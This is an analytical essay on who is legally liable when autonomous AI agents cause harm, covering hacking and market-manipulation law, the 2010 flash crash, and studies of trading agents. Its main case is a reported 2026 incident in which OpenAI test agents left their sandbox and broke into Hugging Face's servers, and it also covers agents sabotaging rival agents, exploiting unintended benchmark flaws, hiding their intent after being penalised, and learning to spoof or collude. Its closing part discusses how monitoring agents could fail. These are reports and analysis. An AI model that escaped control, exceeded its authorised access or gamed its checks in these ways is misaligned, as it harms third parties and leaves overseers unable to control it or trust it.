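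The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act treats access and damage separately. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in return for money. Although his purpose was improper, the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, an agent with full access rights to a system probably stays within its authorised access even when it uses those rights for sabotage.

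The Act also prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorisation, and having full access rights is a much weaker defence to that charge. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager with administrator rights deleted files and disabled backups before leaving his job. He argued that deleting files was part of his work. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had given him permission to cause that damage.

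Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act depends on whether someone entitled to decide had consented to the act. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive emails does not cover a flood of them meant to disrupt its system.

An agent's rights on a server therefore show what it can do, but a court would still ask what the owner had agreed to. The museum presumably agreed to let the agent stop the old ticketing program, since the agent had to replace it. The museum is much less likely to have agreed to let the agent use the same command on the other contractor's work. A written limit on the agent's task would make clearer what the museum had agreed to, and an account without administrator rights would prevent most of the damage.

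A crime still needs a person with the required state of mind. The American damage offence requires intent to cause damage. The main British one requires a person to know that the act is unauthorised, and to intend to impair the computer or be reckless about it. A contractor who only asked for a better ticketing system meets neither test. A contractor who reads that the agent has locked out its rival and then sets it running again is much more likely to meet them. Arguing that the other agent attacked first would not help, because neither statute has an exception for retaliation.

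The agents' records could supply some of the evidence. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it could revoke the others' access and that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

### How the flash crash happened

Agents can do damage without seeing one another as rivals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often when the system was busy, which made the system busier.

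The best-known case of such feedback in a real market is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No news could explain the crash.

The official explanation appears in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which collects reports by staff of the two US regulators concerned, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares. Their findings of September 2010 centre on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. In New York time, the sequence was:

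1. By the early afternoon of a volatile day, there were fewer offers to buy E-minis than usual.
2. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold very little at any time, bought many of these contracts. They soon held more than they wanted and began selling too.
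4. They traded the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.
5. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices fell another 1.7%.
6. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

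FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the details of the fifth step and adds that offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

The fund's program sold more when trading volume rose, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to buy. By the same rule, the 27,000 contracts traded in the fifth step would have led the program to sell about 2,430 more, roughly twelve times as many as the high-frequency traders took on.

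Another study, also called *The Flash Crash*, used detailed trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, holding small positions and trading heavily. They could still have made the fall worse, because the same behavior can have a different effect when buyers are scarce.

### The trader who pleaded guilty

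Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his home in west London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel. His plea agreement with the Department of Justice describes a program that placed about five large sell orders at once, somewhat above the market price. When the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that nobody was likely to accept them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and Sarao bought at the lower prices.

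Sarao used this program for more than four hours on the day of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders over 81,000 times, and those orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders on display. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. Regulators had already found that this imbalance helped cause the sudden shortage of buyers.

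But the program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about five minutes before prices fell fastest. Sarao had also used it on 4 and 5 May, when there was no crash. Fortune (2016) reported that Aldrich and colleagues, who studied the day's trading millisecond by millisecond, considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. His false orders may have made the market more fragile, but they cannot have been enough to crash it on their own.

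Prosecutors did not need to prove that he had crashed the market. The spoofing charge concerned five sell orders on 10 March 2014, with a combined face value of about $140 million. Prosecutors could not have brought that charge over the 2010 crash, because the specific US ban on spoofing took effect only in 2011. The wire fraud charge covered the whole scheme from 2009 to 2014, which earned him at least $12.9 million. He had already spent four months in jail, and he was sentenced to a year of home detention because of his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

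Sarao's guilt was fairly easy to establish because he wanted to place false orders and used a program designed to do it. The other programs in the crash followed lawful instructions, and the damage they did together did not make any of their owners guilty of an offence.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

An owner can also end up with a program like Sarao's without asking for one. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early experiment, used learning by trial and error to study what encourages a trader to spoof. It is weak evidence that programs discover manipulation by themselves, because spoofing was already among the available actions and the program only had to learn when it was profitable.

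In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a trader programmed to spoof into a simulated market with other agents and trained software to recognise the pattern. He then replaced the spoofer with an agent that had learned only to maximise profit. This agent found that spoofing was its best strategy. When Byrd used the recognition software to adjust the agent's rewards, it stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. An owner could therefore use this method as a precaution, provided that someone already knows which pattern to look for.

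Traders can manipulate a market without placing false orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied a program that had to finish with as many shares as it started with, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price. In their market, one large trade moves the price less than several small trades of the same total size.

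An invented example shows how a program can exploit this. Suppose every trade moves the market price by $1, whatever its size, and each share in an order worsens the price the trader gets by 50 cents. Starting at $100, the program buys ten shares one at a time, paying $100.50, then $101.50, and so on up to $109.50, for a total of $1,050. The market price is now $110. The program sells five shares at $107.50 each, the market price drops to $109, and it sells the other five at $106.50 each. It receives $1,070, a profit of $20, without knowing anything about the company. If the first sale of five shares had moved the market price by $5 instead of $1, the second would have brought only $102.50 a share, and the program would have made no profit.

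The learning program found profitable strategies of this kind when prices were moderately volatile, without being told how its trades affected prices. It also did better than a conventional method that was given the form of that relationship but had to estimate its parameters. When prices were very volatile, neither method found a profitable strategy. The program traded against a formula, though, with no other learning agents in the market. The result shows what one agent can discover, whereas Byrd's spoofer profited from other agents' reactions.

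### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading agents can also learn to collude, much as pricing agents do. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with at least two informed traders, each run by a separate Q-learning program. In every period, the programs knew the true value of an asset and chose how much to trade. A market maker, who set the price and completed the trades, saw only the total orders, which included random trades by others. The programs did not communicate.

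Collusion in this market means trading less on what one knows. Suppose a share is worth $112, its price starts at $100, and every share that the two traders buy raises the price they both pay by $1:

| Shares bought | Final price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 3 | $106 | $18 each |
| One buys 4, the other buys 3 | $107 | $20 and $15 |
| Both buy 4 | $108 | $16 each |

Each trader would gain by buying a fourth share, but both are better off if neither does. Their restraint leaves the price at $106 instead of $108, further from the true value of $112, so people who rely on the price have worse information. Dou and colleagues found that prices were less accurate and trading was harder when there was more collusion.

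The programs reached this result in two ways. In the first, there was little random trading, so the last price revealed whether someone had traded aggressively. The programs held back until the price moved sharply, then all traded aggressively for a time, which worked as a punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed little about what the other programs had done, so punishment no longer worked. The programs still kept their orders small because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order lost money by chance, a program lowered its estimate of large orders and rarely tried them again, so the estimate stayed too low. If a large order made too much money by chance, the program repeated it until later results corrected the estimate. The lasting errors were therefore those that discouraged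 large orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Increasing the amount of random trading weakened the first kind of collusion but strengthened the second, so a regulator could not remove both by making prices harder to read. Having more traders reduced both. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a market can work well with foolish traders as long as their mistakes cancel out, but the shared mistakes of similar agents would not cancel out.

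Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs had no agreement and no intent. This is a reasonable legal point. Dou and colleagues themselves write that existing antitrust enforcement largely fails to reach this conduct, and they accept that the second kind would not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, which requires punishment. But the objection does not affect the finding that the programs earned more than competition would allow. As with the pricing experiments, it is less certain that the result carries over to real markets.

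### Intent in the US, effect in the EU

Suppose an investment fund tells an agent to earn as much as it can. Like Byrd's agent, it learns to display large sell orders, buy when the price dips, and then cancel the sell orders. Nobody at the fund suggested this or knows about it.

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. A court can infer a human trader's intent from thousands of cancelled orders. Here the same pattern would show only what the agent had learned to do, and the fund wanted only profit, so a spoofing charge would probably fail. The charge would be much stronger if a manager noticed the cancellations, understood how they made money and left the agent running. A broader CFTC rule against manipulative schemes also covers recklessness,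 so a manager who ignored obvious warnings could face a civil case under that rule.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, orders count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if they hold the price at an artificial level. The regulation expressly covers algorithmic trading. The fund could avoid liability by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts, but a legitimate reason for displaying orders that the agent always cancels is hard to imagine. The fund would therefore probably have broken the regulation, even though nobody there intended to mislead anyone.

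This wider reach applies mainly to fines and other regulatory penalties. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize serious, intentional market manipulation, so a prosecutor in Paris would face much the same difficulty as one in Chicago.

The next table applies the two rules to the other strategies, assuming that no person intended the result. Its entries are a new assessment, since courts have not ruled on most of these situations.

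| What the agents do | US ban on spoofing | EU ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Display orders and cancel them | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
| Push the price up with many small purchases, then sell in large lots | No breach, because the agent carries out every order | Perhaps a breach, if the price is artificial |
| Hold back from trading on what they know | No breach | Probably no breach, because they send no false signal |
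| Sell quickly into a falling market | No breach | Probably no breach, if the owner had a genuine reason to sell |

Because every large order moves the price, a rule based on effect may require an honest trader to explain a trade that happened to look misleading. A rule based on intent avoids this problem, but it gives a fund a reason not to check what its trading agents are doing.

Neither ban fits a crash caused by feedback, since nobody sends a false signal. Regulators instead require firms to control their software. Under EU rules, firms must test their trading algorithms, limit the orders they send and be able to shut them down at once. In 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, without claiming that it had meant to disrupt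 the market.

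## Who is liable when nobody intended the result?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a hacking test, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. But nobody can send an agent to prison, and the people who ran the test did not want the break-in.

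### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no person meets the conditions for blame. People are normally to blame for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behavior. If a lift falls because an engineer fitted a weak cable, the engineer is to blame. But if a machine keeps changing as it learns, its maker cannot foresee what it will do and its user cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either one.

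In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility that might be missing. Culpability means deserving blame or punishment. Moral accountability means being able to explain one's conduct to others, and public accountability means having to answer to public institutions. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. Even if no employee of OpenAI is culpable for the break-in, the company can owe regulators an explanation and have a duty to prevent another break-in.

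The law can also make someone pay without blaming them. In California, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor must pay for the injury even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A responsibility gap is therefore a bigger obstacle to punishment than to compensation.

### Criminal charges against people

In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy described three models for applying criminal law to AI. The simplest treats the machine as an innocent agent. An adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty of theft, and a programmer who makes a factory robot burn the factory down is likewise guilty of arson. This model would cover a gang that builds agents to break into computers. It does not cover the Hugging Face incident, because nobody at OpenAI was using the agents to get into Hugging Face's servers.

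Hallevy's "natural and probable consequence" model covers people who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it. If they were merely careless, they are guilty only of offences that require no more than carelessness. If they were already using the machine to commit another crime, they are liable for the further offence as if they had intended it. OpenAI was running a lawful test, so only the careless version could apply, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not punish careless access. British law has a similar problem, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

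Lawyers disagree about whether the US statute could still apply to a company like OpenAI. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident can claim ignorance. He argues that after the third or fourth incident, companies know what their agents can do.

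Kajunju's argument depends on what a company has to know. Suppose one test run in 1,000 ends in a break-in, and a company does 5,000 runs. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The company can be practically certain of a break-in without knowing which run will cause it or whose servers the agents will enter. A firm digging a long tunnel may be just as certain that some worker will get hurt, but courts do not usually treat it as having knowingly injured that worker. Repeated incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, and recklessness about access is not enough under the US statute.

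Some people compare the attack with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled part of the early internet in 1988. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, was guilty under the same statute although he caused the disruption by accident. But the appeals court held that prosecutors still had to prove he intended the access, though not the damage. Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff intended neither the access nor the damage.

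In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court concluded that a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing" under the statute. Perplexity's users had told the agent to shop, but nobody had given such an order at Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended the access.

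### Charges against the machine or the company

Hallevy's third model would make the machine liable if it carried out the forbidden act and had something equivalent to the required knowledge. OpenAI's agents nearly fit this description, since one wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. But the agents are not legal persons, so a court cannot convict them.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered in 2019 whether legislatures should make AI systems themselves criminally liable. They argue that convicting a system could express society's condemnation of the harm and might deter owners and developers, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered its destruction. They don't think a system's lack of a mind rules this out, since the law already punishes companies. But they conclude that smaller changes would work better, such as new offences of negligence, a named person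 responsible for each system, and wider civil liability.

Later experiments added a practical objection to punishing AI systems. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Lemieux and Abouzeid discuss, penalising a model in training for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning led it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. If punishment means this kind of training, it could remove the kind of evidence that investigators used to understand the Hugging Face attack.

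The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would hold the company liable instead. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A company that replaces its employees with software may escape liability because no employee has a guilty mind. In 2020 Diamantis proposed treating such software as part of the company's mind, much as some philosophers treat a forgetful man's notebook as part of his memory. A court would then treat OpenAI as knowing whatever information its agents had, including that they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers.

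The law professor Paul Ohm made a similar point at a Senate hearing in autumn 2026. According to Johnson, Ohm said reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

Substituting employees for the agents makes the individual agents look guilty, but it leaves more doubt about the company's liability. Employees who broke into another firm's computers to cheat on their employer's exam would be working against the employer, which wanted an honest result. OpenAI's agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. The company could argue that the agents were acting neither within their job nor for its benefit. Diamantis's approach is much better suited to an agent that breaks the law to earn its owner money, and no court has yet adopted it.

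### Claims for compensation

A negligence claim does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The evidence of carelessness is strong. Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and OpenAI resumed the tests in July without running its monitoring software on them.

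OpenAI also had some warning from the test itself. OpenAI staff helped write the paper that introduced ExploitGym. It reported that the earlier model GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which only 120 counted. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the model captured the other 90 through flaws it was not supposed to use. This made it foreseeable that agents would stray from their assigned method, but it is weaker evidence that they would attack another company.

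A negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI has two weaknesses. American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and much of the cost of a break-in is the staff time spent investigating it. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face shares the fault, because its security software detected the attack but did not alert the staff on call.

Vicarious liability would avoid the need to prove carelessness. It makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It does not apply here under existing law because an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person and cannot itself commit a wrong. A widely used American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the question is again whether OpenAI used its instrument carelessly.

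The EU's revised Product Liability Directive suits consumers better. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court may presume either point if the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must apply the directive to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

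The directive would not help Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover property or data used solely for professional purposes. It also starts to apply too late to cover the incident, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", which is misleading because the model reached Hugging Face by escaping from a test. Product liability therefore offers little remedy for harm during development.

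### Investigations and lawsuits after the attack

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Mills reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October. Mills adds that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators".

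State officials have relied mainly on consumer protection law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its safety controls had broken Alabama law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In August, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September. In the autumn, Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

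On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the attack to directly allege computer crime. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, which California's computer crime law prohibits. LASST wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

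LASST must show that it was itself injured, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. This may succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is harder. The agents' traces would show this knowledge if a court attributed them to the company, as Diamantis proposes. Otherwise, LASST needs evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

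California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids this difficulty because neither of its claims requires proof that anyone intended the break-in. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with rights the public shares, and of misleading people about the safety of its tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

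*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the state wants a court order, fines of $2,500 per violation, and for OpenAI to give up any money it gained unlawfully. The total fine will depend on what counts as a violation. Counting one for each of the 700 agents would give $1.75 million, but because the claim concerns misleading statements, the court may instead count the statements or the people they misled. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

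### When the agents have different owners

The Hugging Face case is fairly simple in one respect, because OpenAI built the models, set the test and ran all the agents. A victim faces more difficulty when the agents belong to several companies.

Suppose a wholesaler's agent describes a pallet of damaged batteries as "returned electronics". A haulage firm's agent, which sends all returns to the same shed, stores the pallet beside a heater. The batteries catch fire and destroy the house next door. The homeowner has never dealt with either company and so has no contract to enforce, and the companies hold the messages that would explain the fire in their records.

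The fire would not have happened if either agent had acted differently, but each company can argue that its own agent behaved sensibly given what it knew. The haulage firm can say that it relied on the description, and the wholesaler can say that nobody stores returns beside a heater. If the court accepts both arguments, the homeowner has no claim in negligence.

If the court finds both companies careless, it has to divide the fault. Suppose the loss is $400,000, and the court finds the wholesaler 70% responsible and the haulage firm 30%. If the wholesaler is bankrupt, the amount the homeowner receives depends on local law. Under joint liability, the haulage firm must pay the full $400,000 and may be unable to recover the wholesaler's share. If each company is liable only for its own share, the homeowner receives $120,000.

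Causation is harder to prove when contributions overlap. If 50 companies each run one agent and the agents together overload a website, each company can argue that the site would have failed without its agent. Many courts avoid this problem by asking whether a defendant contributed substantially to the harm. That test works with a few companies, but it is much less certain to work when thousands of companies each sent a handful of requests.

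The EU directive partly provides for such cases. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected products. The homeowner could therefore argue that a safe haulage agent would check a vague description from another company's agent. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the homeowner can claim the full amount from any of them.

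Criminal law provides less basis for liability. The agents' messages do not amount to an agreement between their owners, and the doctrine that combines the knowledge of a company's employees does not extend across separate companies.

### Laws that address the gap

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this law in its suit against OpenAI.

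AB 316 applies to claims by people who say they were harmed, not to prosecutions, and it does not create a new ground for suing. A plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, including knowledge where the law requires it. Defendants can still make other arguments, such as that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. In the battery example, the wholesaler could not defend itself by saying that its agent acted independently, but it could still argue that the haulage firm was at fault.

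Reporting laws are instead meant to ensure that officials learn about incidents that companies might prefer to keep quiet. Under California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, it covers loss of control that causes death or injury, but it covers deception by a model only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nearly all the incidents they studied appear to fall outside the law, though they leave the final answer to a separate legal analysis.

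Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty might cover a model already on the market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is doubtful that it covers OpenAI's internal model, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model's release. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

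Both reporting duties are better suited to harm caused by one developer's model than to harm caused by interaction between agents. If two shops' agents keep prices high, or several firms' trading programs cause a crash, the developer of the underlying models may never find out. The agents' owners might notice, but they usually have no duty to report under either provision. Lemieux and Abouzeid also want regulators to collect data on how many cases companies contained, because data on serious failures alone cannot show how often controls work.

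### Is there really a gap?

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* also questions whether existing law is adequate for crimes that require a guilty mind. It acknowledges the opposing view of former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

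People who deny the gap have a good answer to Matthias's argument about foresight. A defendant can be negligent without having foreseen the exact course of events, as long as this general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could not have predicted which agent would find a login or which server it would enter, but it knew that it was testing persistent agents with strong hacking skills and that some had already reached the internet. California's attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI for this reason, and treats the attack as the result of people's decisions about testing and supervision.

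Some argue that if everyone took reasonable precautions, the harm was an accident, and the law does not have to assign blame for every accident. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines.

This answer is less satisfactory when the companies that create the risk also profit from the agents. A homeowner whose house burns down after software makes two sensible-looking decisions may reasonably object that the companies chose to use the software. That objection supports making the companies pay without proof of fault, as the EU directive does with manufacturers, but it doesn't justify treating them as criminals.

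Those who deny the gap are therefore mostly right about OpenAI's civil liability, where the main obstacles are proof and the type of loss. But the gap exists for offences that require intent or knowledge, and this includes the Hugging Face attack unless new evidence shows that someone at OpenAI knew more. Legislatures could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly release or test dangerous agents, but whether they should is a separate question. Such an offence would punish people for decisions they actually made, but a vague version could also deter companies from running the tests that reveal dangerous behavior.

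### Who should prevent the next incident?

Lemieux and Abouzeid divide active responsibility by who can control the agents, their surroundings or the target. They stress that this division is not a finding of blame or legal liability. In their scheme, a deployer provides the environment in which agents run, and an operator runs a particular agent and gives it instructions.

| Party | What it can do | Failure in 2026 | Where its duty is greatest |
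|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design training and scoring, monitor agents, stop tests | OpenAI did not act adequately on the warnings of late May | Most misconduct by single agents, and collective attacks such as the one on Hugging Face |
| Deployer or testing partner | Isolate agents and state which systems are off limits | A partner's faulty set-up gave Anthropic's agents internet access | Emergent coordination, such as pricing collusion. Shared duty for boundary crossing |
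| Operator | Limit permissions, supervise the agent, disclose who runs it | An anonymous operator's agent published an attack on a software maintainer | Coercion of outsiders |
| Platform or target | Verify accounts, block suspicious traffic, escalate alerts | Hugging Face's software did not alert staff on call | Shared duty for intrusions and coercion |

The AI system has no duty in this scheme because it does not control the conditions that shape its behavior. The developer is therefore responsible for training an agent to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff must pause suspicious activity if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes. A later court could use such a rule as evidence of what a careful developer does.

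The scheme is least convincing for pricing agents. It gives the main duty to the deployers, but each shop can see only its own agent's records. The online marketplace where both agents trade is best placed to notice the problem because it can watch both prices over time, yet Lemieux and Abouzeid do not give platforms a duty to prevent emergent coordination.

Campedelli also proposes using AI agents to police other agents. The policing agents could read messages and react much faster than people. The idea has some support from OpenAI's estimate that monitoring software would have given early warning of the break-in.

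One objection is that police agents may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Even a police agent built on a different developer's model might miss a coded message or accept another agent's false claim of authority. Police agents may also come to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they watch, as the AI analysts of the Hugging Face transcripts often did.

Another objection to police agents is that a company can authorize one to shut down the company's own agents, but not to enter another company's computers to stop an attack. Entering without permission could be a new intrusion. If a police agent shut down a hospital's booking system by mistake, the agent's owner would face the same questions about foresight and fault as OpenAI. Police agents are easier to justify if they only raise alarms and a named person decides what to do, although they would then lose much of their speed advantage.
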